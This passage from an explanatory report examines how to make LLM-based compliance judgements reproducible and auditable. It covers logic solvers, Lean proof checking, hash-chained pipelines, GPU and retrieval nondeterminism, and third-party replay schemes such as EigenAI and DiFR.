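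Allen and colleagues state that the guarantee covers the reasoning, not whether any of the values are true. It would hold equally well if the LLM chose its answers at random. The guarantee also has two conditions. The program must store the LLM's first answer to each question and keep using it, since the logic assumes that a statement's value doesn't change during a proof. The wording put to the LLM must also mean the same as the formula. Storing the answers makes the system repeatable, but an organisation that lost them and asked again could get different answers and different conclusions.

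Allen and colleagues tested how good the values are using six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two sets of 400 factual claims. Asking both questions raised the score by about six points (0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with asking only whether a claim was true. But the score for asking both covers only the 54% of claims that got a definite answer, while the simpler method had to answer every claim. A fairer test would have let the simpler method skip its least confident answers too. About 30% of all results were contradictions.

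A second test used 228 statements about medicines, with some false rules planted among them, such as one declaring opioids non-addictive. The program derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o's answers contradicted 92 of the statements in the collection. These included the claims that all 25 opioids are non-addictive and that 11 beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. An ordinary consistency check would have missed the planted rules because they contradicted nothing else in the collection. Deriving the new statements took 0.006 seconds, while the whole test took almost 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the LLM.

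This is a promising way to look for mistakes in rules people have already approved, but it is less useful for the hospital's own facts. Allen and colleagues point out that an LLM has no information about an item called "compound7", and the same is true of pump 7 or lot 12. The program would have to supply the relevant documents with each question, which brings back all the difficulties of inference from text.

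### What a proof checker covers in mathematics

Mathematics is the field best suited to this design. Mathematicians already define their terms exactly, and users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, share a large library of definitions. A theorem that takes one line to state may need a hundred pages to prove, so a person can compare the short statement with the English and let the computer check the proof.

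The final check also doesn't depend on an LLM. *Position* (2026), which argues for pairing models with exact checkers, cites a system that solved 95% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics. The system could try any step in its search because Lean's core program, the kernel, accepted only valid ones. If another LLM judged the proofs instead, some false ones would get through. But miniF2F supplies its problems already written in formal language, so the system was tested only on problems that had already been translated correctly.

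In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In November, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* reported that about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with checkable proof code. That leaves about 400 for readers to check in the traditional way.

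When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. A reader still has to confirm that the statement matches the manuscript's summary, that any new definitions match their names, and that the code proves the main result and not just a step towards it. The 45% is a share of manuscripts, so it doesn't show how much of each manuscript the code covers. Lean would reject a proof that relied on a wrong sign, so an error of that kind can survive only in a passage that nobody formalised, or in the statement or definitions that Lean takes as given.

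Acar and Goldweber's paper illustrates this boundary. They checked their proofs in Lean, including a theorem that their method always picks a safe formula if the LLM answers "yes" only when "yes" is correct. The method still picked the three unsafe formulas because the LLM didn't meet that condition, and no proof about the method could have ensured that it did.

A hospital gains much less from checking proofs by computer, because its proofs are short relative to the statements a person must read. The derivation about pump 7 has five short steps, and the rule is the longest. Checking the derivation by computer saves the reviewer very little work, and nearly all the risk lies in the line that a person has to read. The results on 14-step problems suggest that the benefit grows with the number of rules that interact.

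### Knowledge that resists formalisation

The most serious objection to this approach is that much of what organisations know has no agreed formal version. *NeuroSTAR* found that vocabulary was the main obstacle to translating driving law, because a formula needs a fixed list of basic statements and the law keeps using terms that aren't on it. The same project removed 48% of the data in existing translation benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. When even test sentences lack one clear translation, a high score may partly reflect agreement with the benchmark's arbitrary choices.

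The problem comes up in Acar and Goldweber's method too. One of their examples is the requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". What counts as authenticated depends on an industry standard for card payments. They leave that standard in English because formalising it would mean deciding in advance what "authenticated" means.

Formalisation forces someone to answer such questions, though it can't settle them. A manufacturer would discover that "in this study" is ambiguous before an auditor did. An organisation doesn't have to formalise everything. It can have an expert or an LLM judge whether an incident is "serious", store that judgement as a fact with the name of whoever made it, and let the solver combine it with the exact rules. An auditor can then see which premises are matters of judgement. If most of the premises behind a verdict are judgements, though,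 the proof adds little, and the organisation might as well store the judgements with their evidence.

### Bugs and time limits in solvers

Solvers are large programs, and some of their bugs can produce wrong answers. The usual protection is to have the solver output a proof and check it with a second, much smaller program. A wrong answer caused by a bug in the search is then accepted only if the checker has a matching bug. Lean's kernel does this checking in mathematics.

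An answer of "no proof found" is harder to check, because it may mean that the conclusion doesn't follow, that the translation is faulty, or that the solver ran out of time. For simple rules like those about pumps, the solver can finish the search. In full first-order logic, the search isn't guaranteed to finish, so a time limit can make the verdict depend on the speed of the computer, as with Cyc. Organisations hope to avoid this by using a solver. Limiting the number of steps instead of seconds removes most of the problem if the software version also stays fixed. The record should show whether the search was completed or interrupted, and the verdict should be "Not satisfied" only if there is a proof that the requirement is violated.

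In the experiments, translation caused far more errors than the solvers did. All 310 of Prover9's errors came from malformed formulas, and Wang and colleagues traced the solver method's mistakes to the formulas the LLM wrote. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore spend it on people who compare the rules with the procedures, and on test cases like the pump with the broken alarm.

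## Case reports of systems built to be rerun and audited

Most organisations will never turn all their documents into formal rules. Several groups have instead built systems that let someone rerun an LLM's work, or at least check the record of it. Each report covers one system, tested by the people who built it, so the evidence shows what is possible rather than what is typical.

### One pipeline, stage by stage

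The most complete example is a product of Suzuki's company. In an experiment separate from his test of commercial deployments, the software checked whether public FDA documents on 83 blood glucose meters met 11 numeric requirements, such as a minimum of two meters. It processed 337 PDF files and produced 776 assessments. At each stage, it computes a hash of the data so that any later change can be detected.

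| Stage | What the system does | What a mismatch that starts here suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | Hashes the PDF as received | Someone replaced the document |
| Text extraction | Copies the text stored in the PDF, and sends scanned pages to an optical character recognition (OCR) model | The OCR model read a scan differently |
| Chunking | Cuts the text into overlapping pieces of up to 1,400 characters | The cutting rule changed |
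| Embedding | Turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning | The embedding model, its settings or the GPU changed |
| Retrieval | Scores every piece of that device's documents against the requirement and keeps the best six | Different evidence reached the LLM |
| Judgement | Has Gemma 4 31B write a label, a comment and quotations | The LLM, its settings or the GPU changed |
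| Quote check | Deletes any quotation that a program can't find in the cited passage | The checking rule changed |
| Record | Stores the result with a hash that includes the previous entry's hash | Someone altered a stored entry |

In the first run, the quote check deleted 41 quotations. This left 32 assessments with no evidence, so the program changed their labels to "Cannot determine". The check catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that are irrelevant to the requirement.

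Suzuki then repeated the whole process from an empty database, changing conditions that shouldn't affect the result. He reversed the order of the documents, processed up to 16 at once, stopped the program midway, moved to another machine with the same type of GPU, and ran it again on a later day. The hashes matched for all 337 documents and all 776 assessments. 746 of the comments were different from one another, so the system wasn't repeating one stock answer.

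Four runs on documents about infusion pumps also matched. That was an easier test, because 422 of the 516 labels were "Cannot determine" and most assessments quoted no evidence.

Nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced these results. The software is proprietary, but he plans to publish the hashes and a small reference version that others can run on the same type of GPU. Independent tests would be valuable because the pipeline relies on vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and Qin and colleagues found mismatches in that mode with a smaller Gemma model.

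### Following one record

Suppose an auditor picks an assessment recorded as Satisfied. The company has kept the PDFs, the retrieved passages, the prompt, the output and all the hashes, along with a manifest of the models, software libraries and settings used at each stage. The original machine had an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, but the auditor has only an H100.

The auditor reruns the assessment. The file and text hashes match, so the documents are the same. The vector hashes differ, as they did for every document when Suzuki made the same GPU change. The prompt hash matches, so the differences in the vectors were too small to change which six passages the LLM received. The output still differs, and the new label is "Cannot determine."

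The auditor now knows that the LLM received the same evidence both times and that the new label arose in the judgement stage. Suzuki writes that the cause lies in the first stage that differs, but here the first difference was harmless, so the auditor also has to compare the hashes after the first mismatch.

On the H100, 650 of the 776 prompts were identical to the originals, but 30 of those 650 labels changed. Four labels also changed among the 126 assessments whose prompts differed. Of these 34 changes, 21 went from Satisfied to Cannot determine, and only one was a reversal between Satisfied and Not satisfied. In 11 cases the LLM's own label stayed the same, but the quote check overrode it on only one of the GPUs. Eleven days later, a second H100 machine gave exactly the same results as the first, so the changes came from the type of GPU and not from chance. The hashes can't show which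 label is right, so an expert has to read the passages.

The output also depended on a scheduling setting that limits how many tokens of waiting prompts the server processes in one step. Lowering the limit from 16,600 to 4,096 changed nothing when Suzuki processed one assessment at a time. With eight at a time, 114 outputs differed from the originals in one run and 122 in another, and the two runs differed from each other on 143. Between six and eight labels changed. With the lower limit, how the server divides the prompts depends on which other requests are waiting, and batch-invariant kernels don't correct for that.

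The two runs that disagreed had identical manifests, so besides recording this setting, the company has to test that its chosen settings give repeatable results under load. The manifest also omits the pipeline's own source code, so a bug fix could change some labels without changing any entry in the manifest.

### Why the search step can change the verdict

An LLM that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still change its verdict if the search step supplies different passages. Suppose the hospital's system sends the LLM the six highest-ranked passages about pump 7, and the recall notice ranks sixth. A clerk then adds a supplier's newsletter that mentions lot 12 several times, and the notice drops to seventh. The LLM no longer receives the notice, so it answers "Cannot determine" every time.

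Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured this kind of displacement with a testing tool called ReproRAG. They ran 100 searches on about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more and repeated the searches. On average, about 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out, and the rest stayed in the same order. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so a perfect search engine would displace roughly the same share of results if the new documents were as relevant as the old ones. The search was working properly, but an auditor who reruns an old request on the updated collection will get different evidence.

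An organisation can avoid this by saving the version of the collection used for each verdict. It can also narrow the search, as Suzuki's system does. That system searches only documents about the device in question, so a new file on another device can't displace any of them.

The search index is another source of variation. Large collections usually need approximate search, which examines only the most promising candidates. One popular method links each passage to its neighbours, and the links can depend on the order in which passages arrive. Wang and Tallent rebuilt such an index five times with fixed random seeds and always got the same results. Suzuki's index also gave the same results each time when he kept the passages in their original order. When he added them in reverse, only 5 of 33 searches returned the same six passages in the same order. All 33 matched once he made the search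 examine more candidates.

Keyword search has a similar weakness, because it gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. In the search program Elasticsearch, deleted documents still count toward a word's rarity for a while. Suzuki added one document and then deleted it, which changed the scores in all 33 searches and the ranking in one.

Replacing the embedding model has a far larger effect. Wang and Tallent compared three widely used models and found that any two shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. A company should test a new embedding model as thoroughly as a new LLM.

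Wang and Tallent found that each embedding model gave identical vectors in repeated runs, even without special settings. They embedded the same texts each time, probably without competing requests. Suzuki found that the vectors changed for nearly every document when a server handled several embedding requests at once without batch invariance. The text extracted by the OCR model also changed without batch invariance, for 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages.

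### Keeping a trail without rerunning

An organisation that uses a hosted model can't control the server, but it can keep evidence of what it sent and received. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which LLMs draft hazard analyses, which set out how a system such as an infusion pump could cause harm. For each run, the tool records its code version, the model, the temperature, the seed and hashes of the input files. For each request to the model, it logs the time, a hash of the prompt and a hash of the response. If someone later presents a response as genuine, an auditor can hash it and compare the result with the log.

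By default, the log contains only hashes, to limit how much sensitive text it holds. The finished analysis is always saved, but nobody can turn a hash back into text, so an auditor who wants to read the prompts will need to get them from somewhere else. An organisation with a duty to keep evidence should store the full text, with access controls if necessary.

A matching hash also proves little if the same person can edit both the text and the log. Suzuki's ledger makes this harder, because altering one entry breaks the link to every later one. But whoever controls the whole ledger could recompute all the hashes, so someone outside the organisation has to hold a copy of the latest hash or sign the entries. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a ledger in which both parties to an exchange sign the entry, so neither can rewrite it alone.

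Tetteh and colleagues state in their introduction that every number in the paper can be replayed from one recorded command. They later concede, more accurately, that providers don't guarantee identical output, and they rely on the hash trail instead. But a hash trail can authenticate a result that a rerun doesn't reproduce, as their own results show. In an early run, the tool covered all eight of its governance principles only under its fullest set of instructions. That pattern disappeared when they reran the test with temperature 0 and a fixed seed.

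### Testing repeatability before use

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), both of IBM, combine an audit trail with tests before deployment. Their system handles financial tasks such as answering questions about annual reports and writing database queries. It logs full prompts and responses, records the version of the document collection, and uses fixed rules to order passages with equal scores.

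One study ran five models 16 times under each condition. At temperature 0, two small models gave identical output every time, while the output of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B matched in only 12.5% of runs. The study concludes that small models suit regulated work better. However, 16 identical runs cannot rule out that a model's output changes in up to about 17% of runs. Model size is also probably not the main obstacle, since Horace He used batch-invariant kernels to get 1,000 identical answers from a model with nearly twice as many weights as GPT-OSS-120B.

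Khatchadourian and Franco also report that repeatable behaviour carries over between local and cloud deployments, but they ran Qwen2.5 locally and Granite on IBM's cloud. Each model's output was repeatable, which doesn't show that one model would give the same answer in both deployments. Testing that would require sending identical requests to the same open model in both places.

Their system includes one check that can catch wrong answers. The totals from a database query must agree with known totals to within 5%. That margin is wide for accounts, since a query could be off by $5 million on a total of $100 million and still pass.

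### Replay by a third party

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for customers who don't trust a model's operator and need someone else to repeat the work. The operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes the request and answer in encrypted form. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. Verifiers then decrypt the request inside a protected part of a processor, run the model again and vote on whether the answer matches byte for byte. If they vote that it doesn't, the operator loses a deposit.

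In the builders' own test, all 10,000 runs matched between two H100 machines, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. The comparison included the model's internal scores, which differed by only about one part in ten million, so the text did not necessarily change in every run.

The design suits disputes that arise quickly better than records that must be kept for ten years. The period for challenges ends, and the service stops releasing old decryption keys after it replaces them, so a later auditor would need the customer's own copy of the request. Alves and colleagues write that anyone can prove "correctness" by repetition, but they mean only that the declared model produced the answer, so a wrong verdict about pump 7 would pass if the model produced it.

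*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for small numerical differences, so the verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU as the provider. The verifier does need a copy of the model, which it uses to process the prompt and the provider's finished answer together and calculate the scores for every token in one pass. This is faster than generating the answer again.

The method relies on how common software samples tokens. The seed determines a random number for each possible token. The software multiplies that number by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can repeat this and measure any disagreement:

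gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the provider's token

In an invented example, the verifier's totals are 14.20 for "Satisfied" and 14.15 for "Not satisfied", and the provider chose "Not satisfied". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.05. A gap of 4 would suggest a different model, a wrong seed or a fault. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. Most of the gaps are zero because more than 98% of tokens match.

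Karvonen and colleagues could detect a model compressed to 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and they recommend checking 5,000 to 10,000 at a time. In Suzuki's first experiment, the model's assessments averaged about 130 tokens, so a check of that size would cover roughly 40 to 80 records. Such a check can show that the provider was generally running the stated model, but it can't certify any single record.

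Tolerance is also a problem for close calls, because either label will pass if the two are nearly tied. The 30 labels that changed between GPUs on identical prompts were probably close calls, which are the cases an auditor would most want to settle.

A verifier also has to decide how much difference is acceptable. For one of the models, a standard program called HuggingFace differed from the reference about as much as a deliberately compressed set-up did. Karvonen and colleagues left HuggingFace out of their main baseline, but another verifier could reasonably have accepted it. The method also needs the model's weights, so only the provider can apply it to a closed model.

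Verifiers will usually replay only a sample of requests. Zhou uses the same formula as for repeated runs to bound how much a sample could miss. A provider that passes 299 randomly chosen checks is probably handling less than 1% of requests differently. Zhou also proves that if one agent in a chain of AI agents can't be verified, every later step is unverified too.

| Design | What it can prove | What it depends on |
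|---|---|---|
| Suzuki's pipeline | The recorded configuration still produces this record | The same type of GPU, and settings that stay repeatable under load |
| Hash trail (Tetteh and colleagues) | The saved text is unaltered | Someone kept the text, and nobody could edit the log |
| Finance tests (Khatchadourian and Franco) | A deployment repeated itself during testing | Nothing important has changed since the test |
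| Exact replay (Alves and colleagues) | The stated model produced this answer | The same type of GPU, and a challenge in time |
| Tolerant replay (Karvonen and colleagues) | The stated model very probably produced this batch of answers | Access to the weights, and usually the seed |

None of these designs proves that a conclusion is right, because a verdict based on a mistyped lot number could pass every check in the table.

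Regenerating a record doesn't prove when the original was made. Someone could run a deterministic pipeline today and put last year's date on the result, and it would still match on every rerun. Only a third party's signature or timestamp would expose the false date.

### Archiving the model, the software and the hardware

Suzuki recommends archiving the model weights, the drivers and the containers (packaged copies of the software) together with the records. The archive should also include the pipeline's source code. His pipeline uses four models: two for OCR, one for embedding, and the LLM. Storage is cheap, and the LLM takes up only about 31 gigabytes, since it has 31 billion weights at about one byte each.

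Alves and colleagues require operators to identify each container by its hash, because a name could later point to a different version. They also traced some of their early mismatches to faulty memory chips, and fixed this by turning on error correction. An auditor who puts a ten-year-old machine back into use may well have the same problem, and should test the machine on known records before attributing mismatches to the software.

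Hardware is the hardest part to preserve. Suzuki set up his second H100 machine from a disk image of the first, which shows that the software can be copied faithfully. But the results were only eleven days apart, and a substitute GPU may not work at all. The A100 he had planned to use for the comparison couldn't run his configuration.

A company can keep a spare machine, but it will eventually have to move to new hardware. While both types still work, it should rerun its records on the new one and list the differences. One pass through the 776 judgements took 20 minutes and about 76 cents' worth of GPU time. Reviewing the results would take longer. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each of the 34 changed labels would need eight and a half hours. Some records with unchanged labels also need review, because only 117 of the 776 outputs were identical in full, and the others may cite different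 evidence.

The new outputs then become the reference for future reruns. The company should also keep the old ones, because the experts based their decisions on them.

None of this is possible with a hosted model, because the customer never has the weights. A company that chooses an open model should download the weights and record their hash before the first verdict, since the site that distributes them could later remove or replace the files.
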